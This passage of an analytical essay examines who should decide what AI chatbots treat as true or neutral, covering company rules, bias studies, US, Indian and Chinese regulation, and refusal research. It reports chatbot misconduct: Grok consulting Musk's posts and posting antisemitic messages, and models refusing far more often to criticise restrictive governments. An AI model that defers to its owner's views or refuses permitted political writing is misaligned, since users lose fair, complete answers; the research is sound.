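All four versions are suitable only for open questions, and somebody has to decide which ones are open. Maximum equal approval shows this most clearly. Suppose researchers surveyed people who believe the 2020 US election was stolen and people who don't. An answer that simply said Biden won would get little approval from the believers, and the highest-scoring answer might leave the matter undecided. Stray limits the definition to controversial topics and accepts that better evidence ought to persuade people. But the 2020 election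 is controversial, so a developer needs another reason to exclude it.

The companies' own rules require the same decision. OpenAI wants a straightforward answer where there is no "valid opposing perspective", and OpenAI decides which perspectives are valid. The first premise of the argument for neutrality is therefore false, because an AI system needs an arbiter to decide whether it should take sides, even if it then takes none.

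Defenders of neutrality can reply that deciding which questions are open is a much smaller job than answering them. A developer can treat the taxation of wealth as an open question without knowing the right tax rate. People who disagree about the answer can also agree on whether the question is open. Many people who want higher taxes on the rich, for example, accept that a reasonable person could oppose such taxes. A company that had to classify a few hundred questions could publish its reasons for each classification, but it could never publish its reasons for every answer its AI gives.

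This reply is convincing for taxes, and it applies to many ordinary political questions. It fails where one side's main claim is that the question is closed. A balanced answer is a defeat for the editors who wanted Wikipedia to state the Gaza genocide as fact, and for people who regard equal rights for gay people as settled, because it treats the question as open. Neutrality also leaves the factual parts of an open question undecided. A chatbot that discusses a wealth tax has to say something about how much money the tax would raise, so the developer needs a source for that estimate.

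### What the companies have written down

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgment. On factual questions, OpenAI tells ChatGPT to rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, ChatGPT should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights are wrong, for example when asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal.

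OpenAI's rule is to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it, rather than equal space. These measures can conflict, as they do on whether fraud decided the 2020 election, and the rule doesn't settle which should prevail. OpenAI concedes that remaining neutral on topics some people consider morally wrong may be controversial. Some users would also find at least one of its prescribed answers offensive. The model should say yes when asked for a one-word reply on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war.

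This text dates from October 2025. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes list no change to the rules on moral and political neutrality. The August update clarifies how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for leading questions, such as those about election fraud.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want the chatbot to be fair and to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. It should avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. But giving deliberately noncommittal answers to avoid controversy counts as "epistemic cowardice" and breaks the rules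 on honesty.

The most important rule for the use of official sources is the calibration rule. Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when official bodies disagree. An official statement therefore counts as evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, but never settles a question by itself. This rule lets Claude contradict the CDC's November 2025 page on vaccines and autism, and would have let Claude recommend masks in April 2020, when the WHO did not. OpenAI's preference for the best-supported scientific position should lead to much the same answer on vaccines, although its rule doesn't mention that an official body could be wrong.

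The calibration rule doesn't list the circumstances in which an official body deserves less trust, so it depends heavily on how well the model weighs evidence. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be cautious about *acting* on its own conclusions because it often lacks context, people may be trying to deceive it, and the same mistake can recur in many conversations. The same reasons apply to contradicting a health agency. For example, a user could paste in three invented studies. The rule is probably still right, because a chatbot that deferred to official sources would change its answer whenever a minister rewrote a web page. It would be safer if Claude also had to tell the user which official body disagrees, and why.

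Askell and Carlsmith admit that their approach to ethics is not fully neutral. Where they can't be neutral, they aim for value judgments that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with. This is close to Stray's definition but doesn't require a survey. An article from the University of Oxford points out that the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version doesn't mention human rights by name. Its ethical standards overlap with some human rights, including privacy and equal treatment, but don't clearly include others, such as freedom of religion. The UN declaration has its own gaps, but it gave outsiders a text that Anthropic had not written and could not revise.

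Anthropic and OpenAI both treat neutrality as a default that businesses using their models can change. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a business that builds on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for instance to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice. OpenAI gives the example of a business that instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users of such a product may not know that the business has changed the default, but it forbids this customisation where people expect objectivity, above all in ChatGPT itself.

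Under Google's public guidelines, its Gemini app should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. In practice, Gemini has sometimes declined to answer, as it did when researchers gave it political quizzes.

xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. By early July the instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

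Days later, users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering. Nothing in the published instructions told it to do this, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Users found it because the app displayed the searches. xAI said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it looked for what the company or Musk might think. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

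### How slanted the chatbots are

Researchers have measured chatbots' slant in several ways, and the same chatbot can look very different depending on the method. The oldest method is to give the chatbot a political quiz. Brookings gave seven chatbots the 62-question Political Compass Test and Pew's 16-question quiz. It asked every question three times and used the most frequent answer. The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left, as in earlier studies. Gemini repeatedly refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it.

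Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings also cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions had shifted right between May and July 2025. Changing a chatbot's answers to some political questions doesn't seem to give it a consistent ideology.

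Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to nearly everything and rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. Truth Search, from Trump's conservative network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all with a conservative bent, but still scored as more liberal than conservative. Its owners had evidently controlled its sources without controlling its answers. Almost all the other chatbots rated both parties at 50 or didn't respond, including ones that leaned left on policy. A chatbot can therefore easily rate the parties equally, but an equal rating is weak evidence of how it handles the issues that divide them.

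Quizzes force a model to pick an option, which few users do. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that the company wrote on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of response, such as a persuasive essay, story or joke, from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded how often a model acknowledged the other side and how often it refused.

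| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

All six models now have successors, so the scores matter mainly as an example of the method. Grok came second only months after users caught it searching for its owner's opinions. This was possible because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still give its own view when asked. The scores don't show which side got the better response when a pair was uneven.

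The models rank differently on other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Grok 4 in 34%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. It is debatable whether an essay should mention the other side when the user asked for persuasion, so Anthropic was sensible to report the acknowledgment of opposing views separately.

Anthropic set the standard, trained its models to meet it, picked the topics and used its own model as the grader, so the test may favour Claude. It also gave Claude standing instructions that include the ideal behaviours, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. However, the company ranked two rivals' models above its own, which would be unexpected if the test were rigged, and published the prompts so that others can repeat the work. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% agreement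 in a similar exercise with human graders. But two AI graders may agree because they apply the same mistaken standard of fairness. The gaps between the top four models are also too small to support a ranking.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This is a disagreement about what neutrality is, because a grader who cares about tone will pass a polite evasion that a grader who cares about equal help will fail.

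Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. An AI grader can only guess whether it does, so it makes sense to ask people. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed, which makes the result hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But perceived slant is a poor measure for settled questions, where an accurate answer may seem partisan to many people.

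*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these tests and concerns party positions. The researchers used the official replies that parties gave to the German Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart before the 2025 elections. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage explaining a party's position and asked what the position was. In other versions of the test, they removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory passage, or changed it in other ways. Three smaller AI models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, free of praise or blame, and suitably confident.

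In the German results, the models scored 98% on impartiality but 85% on confidence. They rarely took sides, but they often presented uncertain evidence as certain. A company that tests only for political balance would miss this overconfidence. The overall score was 97% when the passage was clear, 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other. GPT and Qwen often resolved a contradiction by adopting whichever passage came first.

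When the relevant passages were missing, GPT always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually noted that the evidence was missing, then often answered from memory. These answers were right 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count them as failures because nothing in the text the models received supports them. They also warn that parties change their positions after a model's training ends. Many voters would probably still prefer a clearly labelled answer from memory to no answer, at least from Claude.

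The models scored noticeably lower on one part of impartiality because they toned down the parties' language, the far-right AfD's most and the centre-left SPD's least. The AfD's scores improved more than any other party's when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". A calm, even tone is therefore not equally fair to everyone, because it changes a radical party's message more than a moderate party's. An AfD voter in one of Stray's surveys might well complain that the answer left out the party's point. This finding needs some caution, since the judges disagreed more about softened language than about anything else in the impartiality score, and an AI model had rewritten and intensified the passages beforehand.

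### Companies as arbiters

Companies already have the last word in most of these cases, and there is a reasonable argument that they should:

1. A chatbot has to respond somehow, so somebody must choose its default behaviour before anyone uses it.
2. The company that trains it is best placed to choose, test and change that behaviour.
3. Users who dislike the result can switch to a competitor.
4. So the company should be the arbiter.

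The first premise is true. The second shows only that a company must carry out the decision, which someone else could make. In 2023, Anthropic trained Claude partly on a standard that others had written. The third would protect users if they could tell when an answer was slanted, but a selective answer looks much like a complete one. Switching also helps less if most of the alternatives lean the same way, as the quizzes suggest. Competition does at least prevent any single company from deciding for everybody, as an arbiter with a monopoly could.

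Companies are competent where the evidence is plentiful and public. Their chatbots mostly give accurate answers about vaccines, and engineers can test millions of responses. But nothing suggests that people who are good at training language models are unusually good at deciding whether a moral question is open. One sign of this is that both companies employ capable people, yet their published rules use different ways to decide which questions are open.

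The companies' weakest point is their insulation from pressure. Musk could change Grok's answer overnight, and companies also depend on customers, investors and governments. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", which by then included neutrality requirements for systems the government buys. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed anything to please the administration. Anthropic had trained its models on even-handed character traits since early 2024, and Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved to the right. Still, nobody outside the companies can see what pressure they are under or how they respond to it.

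Anthropic's questions about legitimate power are a useful check on the company itself. Its constitution for Claude lists building better products among the fair ways to gain power, but people who chose to use Claude didn't thereby choose Anthropic to decide which political questions are open. On accountability, Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* observes that AI developers increasingly combine the functions of a legislature, an executive and a court, because they write the rules, enforce them and settle disputes about them. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* adds that the document doesn't say who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve the changes. OpenAI has used public input to revise some of the wording of its rules, but the company decides what to adopt.

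Anthropic does best on transparency. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits the document with contributing meaningfully to transparency and accountability in an industry where secrecy is normal. The constitution defines its terms, gives examples and acknowledges conflicts between values. OpenAI's Model Spec deserves similar credit for its worked answers, which let critics object to particular sentences. Government agencies rarely explain in such detail how they decide what to tell the public.

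Published rules also make some errors easier to find, because outsiders can compare a chatbot's behaviour with the company's promises. Companies can then act quickly. xAI changed Grok's instructions within days of the discovery that it was consulting Musk's posts, and Anthropic corrected one of the figures in its even-handedness study after eleven days. But a user who thinks a chatbot wrongly treats a question as settled has nobody independent to appeal to. Brookings complains that the companies' own bias tests lack transparency and may never have had an outside audit. This complaint fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI described its roughly 500 test prompts but gave others no way to reproduce the results.

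The constitution and the Model Spec give only a few examples of questions the companies treat as settled, such as the shape of the Earth and the wrongness of slavery. A dated list with reasons would let critics challenge a single entry instead of arguing about whether a chatbot is "woke". It would also attract lobbying, since anyone who wanted a question reopened or closed would know which entry to target.

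## Governments as judges of what AI says

An AI company can ignore a user's complaint, but a government can demand documents, impose fines or ban the product. In a democracy, the people who hold these powers answer to voters. The worry is that governments would often be judging claims about themselves, since many of the most disputed questions are about governments.

### The case for the state and the case against

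The argument for making an elected government the arbiter goes roughly like this:

1. At the moment, companies that nobody elected decide what their AI systems treat as true.
2. Voters choose a government and can remove it.
3. Only a government can force a company to correct an answer or reveal how it produced it.
4. So an elected government should have the last word.

The argument is most convincing for ordinary consumer protection. FDD, a Washington think tank, points out in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance. Governments already stop companies from lying about medicines and cars, so it would be odd to exempt chatbots.

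An election gives a government legitimacy but doesn't make it competent to judge facts. Voters can also remove a bad government only if they can find out what it did, and a government that controls what chatbots say about its record controls some of the evidence voters use to judge it.

The third premise is close to true, but it only shows that governments should enforce a standard. Somebody else could write it.

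Opponents rely on the old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. John Locke used it in 1690 to explain why people need governments, since without one they judge their own disputes and favour themselves. He then used it to argue against absolute monarchs, who are also only human and have nobody above them. Both arguments apply to AI. Elon Musk was judging his own cause when he rewrote Grok's answers, which is a reason to want an outside judge. But a government that rules on what chatbots may say about its wars, its prices or its elections is also judging its own cause.

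This objection applies only to questions in which the government has a stake. A ministry has no particular reason to lie about the boiling point of water, for example. Even when the government has a stake, its word is nearly conclusive on facts it decides itself, such as tax rates. The objection is strongest for claims about how the government has behaved and for political views that help or hurt it.

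A defender of the state can reply that a government isn't a single person. Judges rule against ministers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures that contradict the president. This is a good reply when the body that decides is independent of the people who would gain from its decisions, so a lot depends on which part of the government a law puts in charge.

### What the US government asks of the AI it buys

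In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In December the head of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies how to apply it. The rules cover language models that agencies buy, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to follow them. A model has to meet two principles:

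- **Truth-seeking.** It must answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, it must acknowledge the uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** It must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

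Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it scored in tests, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, what its filters block, how it did on tests that use paired political prompts, and what the company changed to comply with another government's regulations. Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

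These are fairly modest demands for a customer to make. The large developers already publish most of the documents, and any buyer may specify what it wants. The principles don't make the government's own statements the standard of truth. A model that told an official that Biden won the 2020 election would be following the first principle.

The second principle is hard to apply because neither the order nor the memo explains how to tell an ideological judgment from a finding. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma and gives none from the political right. The memo omits the example. If a model tells an official that the president's tariffs raised prices, an economist would call that an empirical claim, but the official's boss might call it partisan, and the boss's agency decides whether to act. A vendor could challenge the end of its contract in court,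 but a company that hopes for more government business may prefer to change the model. If it sells the same model to the public, those users get the changed version too.

### When steering an answer counts as deception

The memo explicitly leaves aside rules for private uses of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act, has proposed to fill that gap. Under the usual test, described in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.

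The FTC has applied this test to AI before. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, accepts that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and lists several recent cases about misrepresented performance. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". An investigator can check that claim by testing whether the product does a lawyer's work.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed something broader. A second executive order had told it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter an AI model's "truthful outputs". Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out the theory, which has six steps:

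1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output they can reasonably achieve.
2. Customers therefore expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company deliberately steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideology, less public criticism or compliance with a state law.
4. It doesn't disclose this clearly enough to change what customers expect.
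5. The company has then probably deceived its customers, whatever its motive.
6. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, so federal law prevails.

For the second step, the FTC cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The finding shows that people trust chatbots, but not that they have a definite idea of what the chatbot is optimising. Under the theory, ordinary mistakes don't count as deception because they are unintended. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough.

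The FTC's theory is narrower than the political language around it. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser at the agency, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the theory concerns what companies claim about their models. A false or slanted answer is not in itself an offence. A company may build a left-wing or right-wing chatbot if it says so.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still thinks the FTC would become an arbiter of truth. In the precedents the FTC cites, the deception was easy to verify: a health product with no supporting study, charges that customers never agreed to, and hidden fees. The AI companies' marketing that the FTC quotes is much vaguer, such as a description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Cato asks how the agency would tell a biased model from one that favours a view because the evidence supports it, and how much bias would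 be acceptable. It adds that few people would want the FTC to rule on whether Fox News was "Fair & Balanced", as the network once called itself.

Moriarty's reading answers part of this objection. If the FTC found a written instruction to favour one party, it could prove steering without knowing the right answer to any political question. But the FTC's example is a model trained to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. To call that a distortion, the agency needs a view about what the facts are, so Cato is right that it would end up judging the content on such questions.

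The FTC would also be judging content under political pressure. Moriarty notes that the commission no longer has any members from the opposing party. When the commission announced the proposal after a 2–0 vote, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that public comments would help it form a policy that advances the president's goal of American dominance in AI (FTC 2026). Cato warns supporters that a later commission could use the same power to favor opposing views, for instance by treating affirmation of gender identity as the accurate view.

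Cato gives another example that is awkward for the government. After the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, Anthropic released it again with stricter filters, which send certain questions to less capable models. Users who ask those questions get worse answers because of a goal that isn't theirs. Anthropic could probably defend itself by disclosing the filters. But under the FTC's theory, a company might have to warn customers about the effects of changes it made to satisfy another part of the same government.

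*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, disputes the theory by arguing that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. An employer who buys a hiring tool wants good candidates but doesn't expect the tool to break civil rights law to find them. EPIC concludes that complying with those laws can't mislead anyone, and that a discriminatory tool may itself be an unfair practice. The FTC took that view of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system, which harmed Black, Asian, Latino and female customers in particular.

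This is a good answer where the law is well known, but less so for a general chatbot, because few users could guess that a state's liability rules had changed the chatbot's response. The FTC is right, at least, that telling them would be better.

The sixth step is the weakest. The FTC's main example is Colorado, which passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems and replaced it in May 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC thinks the new version raises similar concerns because companies could be liable for discrimination caused by their customers. But Moriarty explains that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it does, so the two don't obviously conflict. EPIC adds that only Congress can override state AI laws, and Congress has declined to. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them.

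The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not seem to be in force. At the end of August its official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no news of its adoption had followed by early December. Even a final version would be guidance rather than a binding rule, though a company that fears an investigation may change its chatbot anyway.

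### India's fact-check unit

An Indian court has ruled on a law that made the government the judge of claims about itself. In April 2023 India's central government amended its rules for online platforms so that a government fact-check unit could identify "fake or false or misleading" material about "any business of the Central Government". A platform that left such material online risked losing its legal immunity for what users post.

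The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. In January 2024 the two judges disagreed. Neela Gokhale would have upheld it, partly on the grounds that the government is best placed to know the facts about its own business and that anyone who disagreed could still go to court. Gautam Patel would have struck it down, and one of his objections was that the government would be judging its own cause. The government set up the unit that March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel, and the High Court struck the amendment down.

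Gokhale's first point is true of many questions. If someone posts that the government has cancelled a train or changed a pension rule, the ministry knows whether it has. But "any business" of the government also includes how many people died in an epidemic and whether a minister took a bribe. The government may still know the most about these matters, but it also has more reason to hide what it knows. The amendment did not distinguish between these two kinds of claim.

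Her second point puts the burden on the wrong party. A platform that carries millions of posts has little reason to risk its immunity for one of them, so it would remove most posts the unit rejected long before a court considered them. Chandurkar found the words "fake", "false" and "misleading" too vague. He also saw no reason to police claims about the government online but not in print, and found that the state has no duty to ensure that citizens receive only information its unit hasn't rejected.

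Under the ruling, the government's press office, which has run a fact-checking service since 2019, can still publish corrections, and platforms, readers and chatbots may weigh them like any other official source. The court objected to giving the government's version legal force. An AI developer could draw the same distinction by having its system always report what a ministry says about itself without treating that account as final.

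Indian officials have other ways to pressure companies. In February 2024, while the case was ongoing, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies that way, and a minister publicly accused Google of breaking the platform rules. A week later the IT ministry advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but it dropped that demand within two weeks, after the industry protested. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court upheld Sahyog, an online portal through which officials tell platforms to remove material they consider unlawful.

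### China's test for chatbots

China has gone much further than India or the US. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". These services may not produce content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. The Measures also ban discrimination and require respect for privacy, as many countries' laws do.

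The government softened the rule about truth before the Measures took effect. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be "true and accurate". The final text only requires companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable. The change was sensible, since no developer could guarantee that every answer is true. But the ban on subversive content stayed, so companies have a firmer duty to avoid offending the state than to be accurate.

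A technical standard turns these duties into an exam. Regulators published the first version in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. It also needs two further lists of at least 500 questions each:

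| Questions | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Ones it should refuse | Refuse at least 95% of them |
| Ones it should answer | Refuse no more than 5% of them |

The second list has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything political. The model has to give answers that officials will accept. The state therefore decides which answers count as correct on subjects in which it has a large stake, and the test rewards conformity even where the official answer is wrong. Companies write most of the questions themselves and have to guess what a regulator would object to, which probably makes them more cautious than the written rules require.

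The Chinese system does well on only one of the four tests for an arbiter, the ability to enforce. Its standard is at least public, and its limit on refusals protects users from a chatbot that won't discuss anything. But the officials who judge the answers aren't independent of the party they protect, voters can't remove them, and Chinese newspapers can't campaign to have a political answer corrected.

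*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports how models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model declined to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama declined fewer than 3%. Chinese developers have since released newer models, but the legal duties behind the refusals remain. State media in the training data could also explain slanted answers, but it explains outright refusals less well, because training on propaganda would tend to make a model repeat it.

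### Refusals to criticise governments abroad

China's Measures don't apply to someone in Australia who uses an American chatbot. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether restrictive laws might affect such a user anyway. Meta created and funds the Board, a body of experts, to review the company's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in English through an Australian internet connection. The tests bypassed the companies' own apps and any extra filters in them.

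The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It checked the choice against ratings from Freedom House, a US organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House rates the first five "not free" and the other five "free". For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole. They made seven requests about each target and repeated each request so that it was made five times. Excluding technical failures, they collected 13,524 responses.

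| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify or joke about violence | 94% | 92% |

The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of a restrictive government, though no less willing to give an opinion about one. When they gave an opinion, they were less likely to tell the user to support a restrictive government, but also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against it, often because of the danger.

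Refusal rates differed widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests to criticize permissive governments and 59% of requests to criticize restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the former and 30% of the latter. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group. A company can evidently build a model that treats the two groups alike, though the few limits on what Grok writes about people have caused other problems.

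DeepSeek's two models refused 4% to 7% of requests for permissive governments and 30% to 35% for restrictive ones, close to Llama's rates. This similarity is surprising given the large gap in the test about Chinese politics, but that test used different requests, and China is only one of the five restrictive countries combined here. The DeepSeek rates are also less certain because a table elsewhere in the study appears to have swapped the labels for DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. The overall figures of 14% and 34% don't depend on the labels.

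The study cannot show why the models refused more often. The possible causes the Board lists are biases in the training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, or some mix of them. The models' own explanations don't settle the question. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, it cited the law against insulting him, but a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its refusal. When asked about Xi Jinping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader", but it then wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

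One innocent explanation is that the refusals were meant to protect the user. The request opened by mentioning a protest in the country, so someone might hand out the flyer there, which could lead to years in prison in Thailand but is safe in Chile. The models refused flyers more often than poems, which fits this explanation, though a satirical poem about the Thai king is also risky. A warning would protect the user better than a refusal and still leave the choice to them.

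The results for Taiwan don't fit a simple explanation based on local law. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for criticism about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The models may treat anything close to the dispute with China as sensitive, which would also push up their refusals about China itself. The study covers only ten places, chosen by hand, so it can't separate this effect from any effect of local law.

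The Board judges the refusals by international human rights law, which gives political criticism especially strong protection. The treaty it relies on, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is a better standard here than any national law because governments agreed in it to limit their own power to silence critics. But the treaty binds only states. Companies have a weaker responsibility to respect it, and it doesn't oblige them to write a flyer for anyone. The stronger complaint is that the refusals are selective, which gives intolerant governments an unearned advantage.

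All ten models now have successors, so the rates for each company are out of date. The Board warns against drawing conclusions about any one version. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a new model by changing only the name of the country.

### Asking governments what they have asked for

If companies restricted their models at governments' request, there should be records of it. In 2026 the Oversight Board filed freedom of information requests with 16 government agencies: six in Brazil, four each in India and the UK, and one each in Germany and South Africa. The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the answers, to have models produce or withhold particular information, or to have them promote or avoid particular views. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), written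 by a member of the Board, describes the results.

None of the 16 supplied what the Board asked for. South Africa's communications department didn't formally reply. All the Brazilian and German agencies, three of the Indian ones, and Britain's Home Office and communications regulator, Ofcom, said they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said the search would cost too much, and didn't answer a narrower request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held most of the information. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal.

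These replies are weak evidence of hidden pressure. Many of the agencies may have told the truth, since an agency that has never contacted an AI company has nothing to disclose. The Election Commission's answer is harder to explain that way, because an agency with no records would have no obvious need to call them a trade secret. Requests like these also miss pressure that leaves no official record, such as a minister's angry post about Gemini. And they leave out the governments that people worry about most, because the Board picked countries where such requests have some chance of working.

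The companies could publish the same information. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish how many government requests they receive for users' data and how many they comply with, and OpenAI publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. Readers can learn little from these publications about what governments want changed in the models' answers. The Board recommends that companies disclose every government request that affects a model's output and tell users when a legal restriction or official pressure has shaped a reply. A user who saw such a notice could look for the missing answer elsewhere. Large social media platforms have published counts of government removal requests for years, so AI companies could make these disclosures without waiting for a new law.

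## Experts, courts, crowds and citizens as judges

Companies and governments have a stake in many of the answers they would judge. Fact-checkers, expert panels, courts, volunteers and samples of citizens often have a smaller stake, and people have already tried using all of them to judge what chatbots say or how they should behave.

### Fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers pick a public claim, look for evidence and publish a verdict with their reasons. PolitiFact, one of the best-known fact-checkers in the US, uses six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and a panel of its editors votes on the rating for each claim.

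*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims, using PolitiFact's ratings as the correct answers. The score, macro F1, measures how well a model finds the claims that belong under each rating without including others, averaged over the six ratings. A perfect score is 1. Ordinary models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reasoned at length scored only 0.06 higher on average, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, and web search helped some models but not others.

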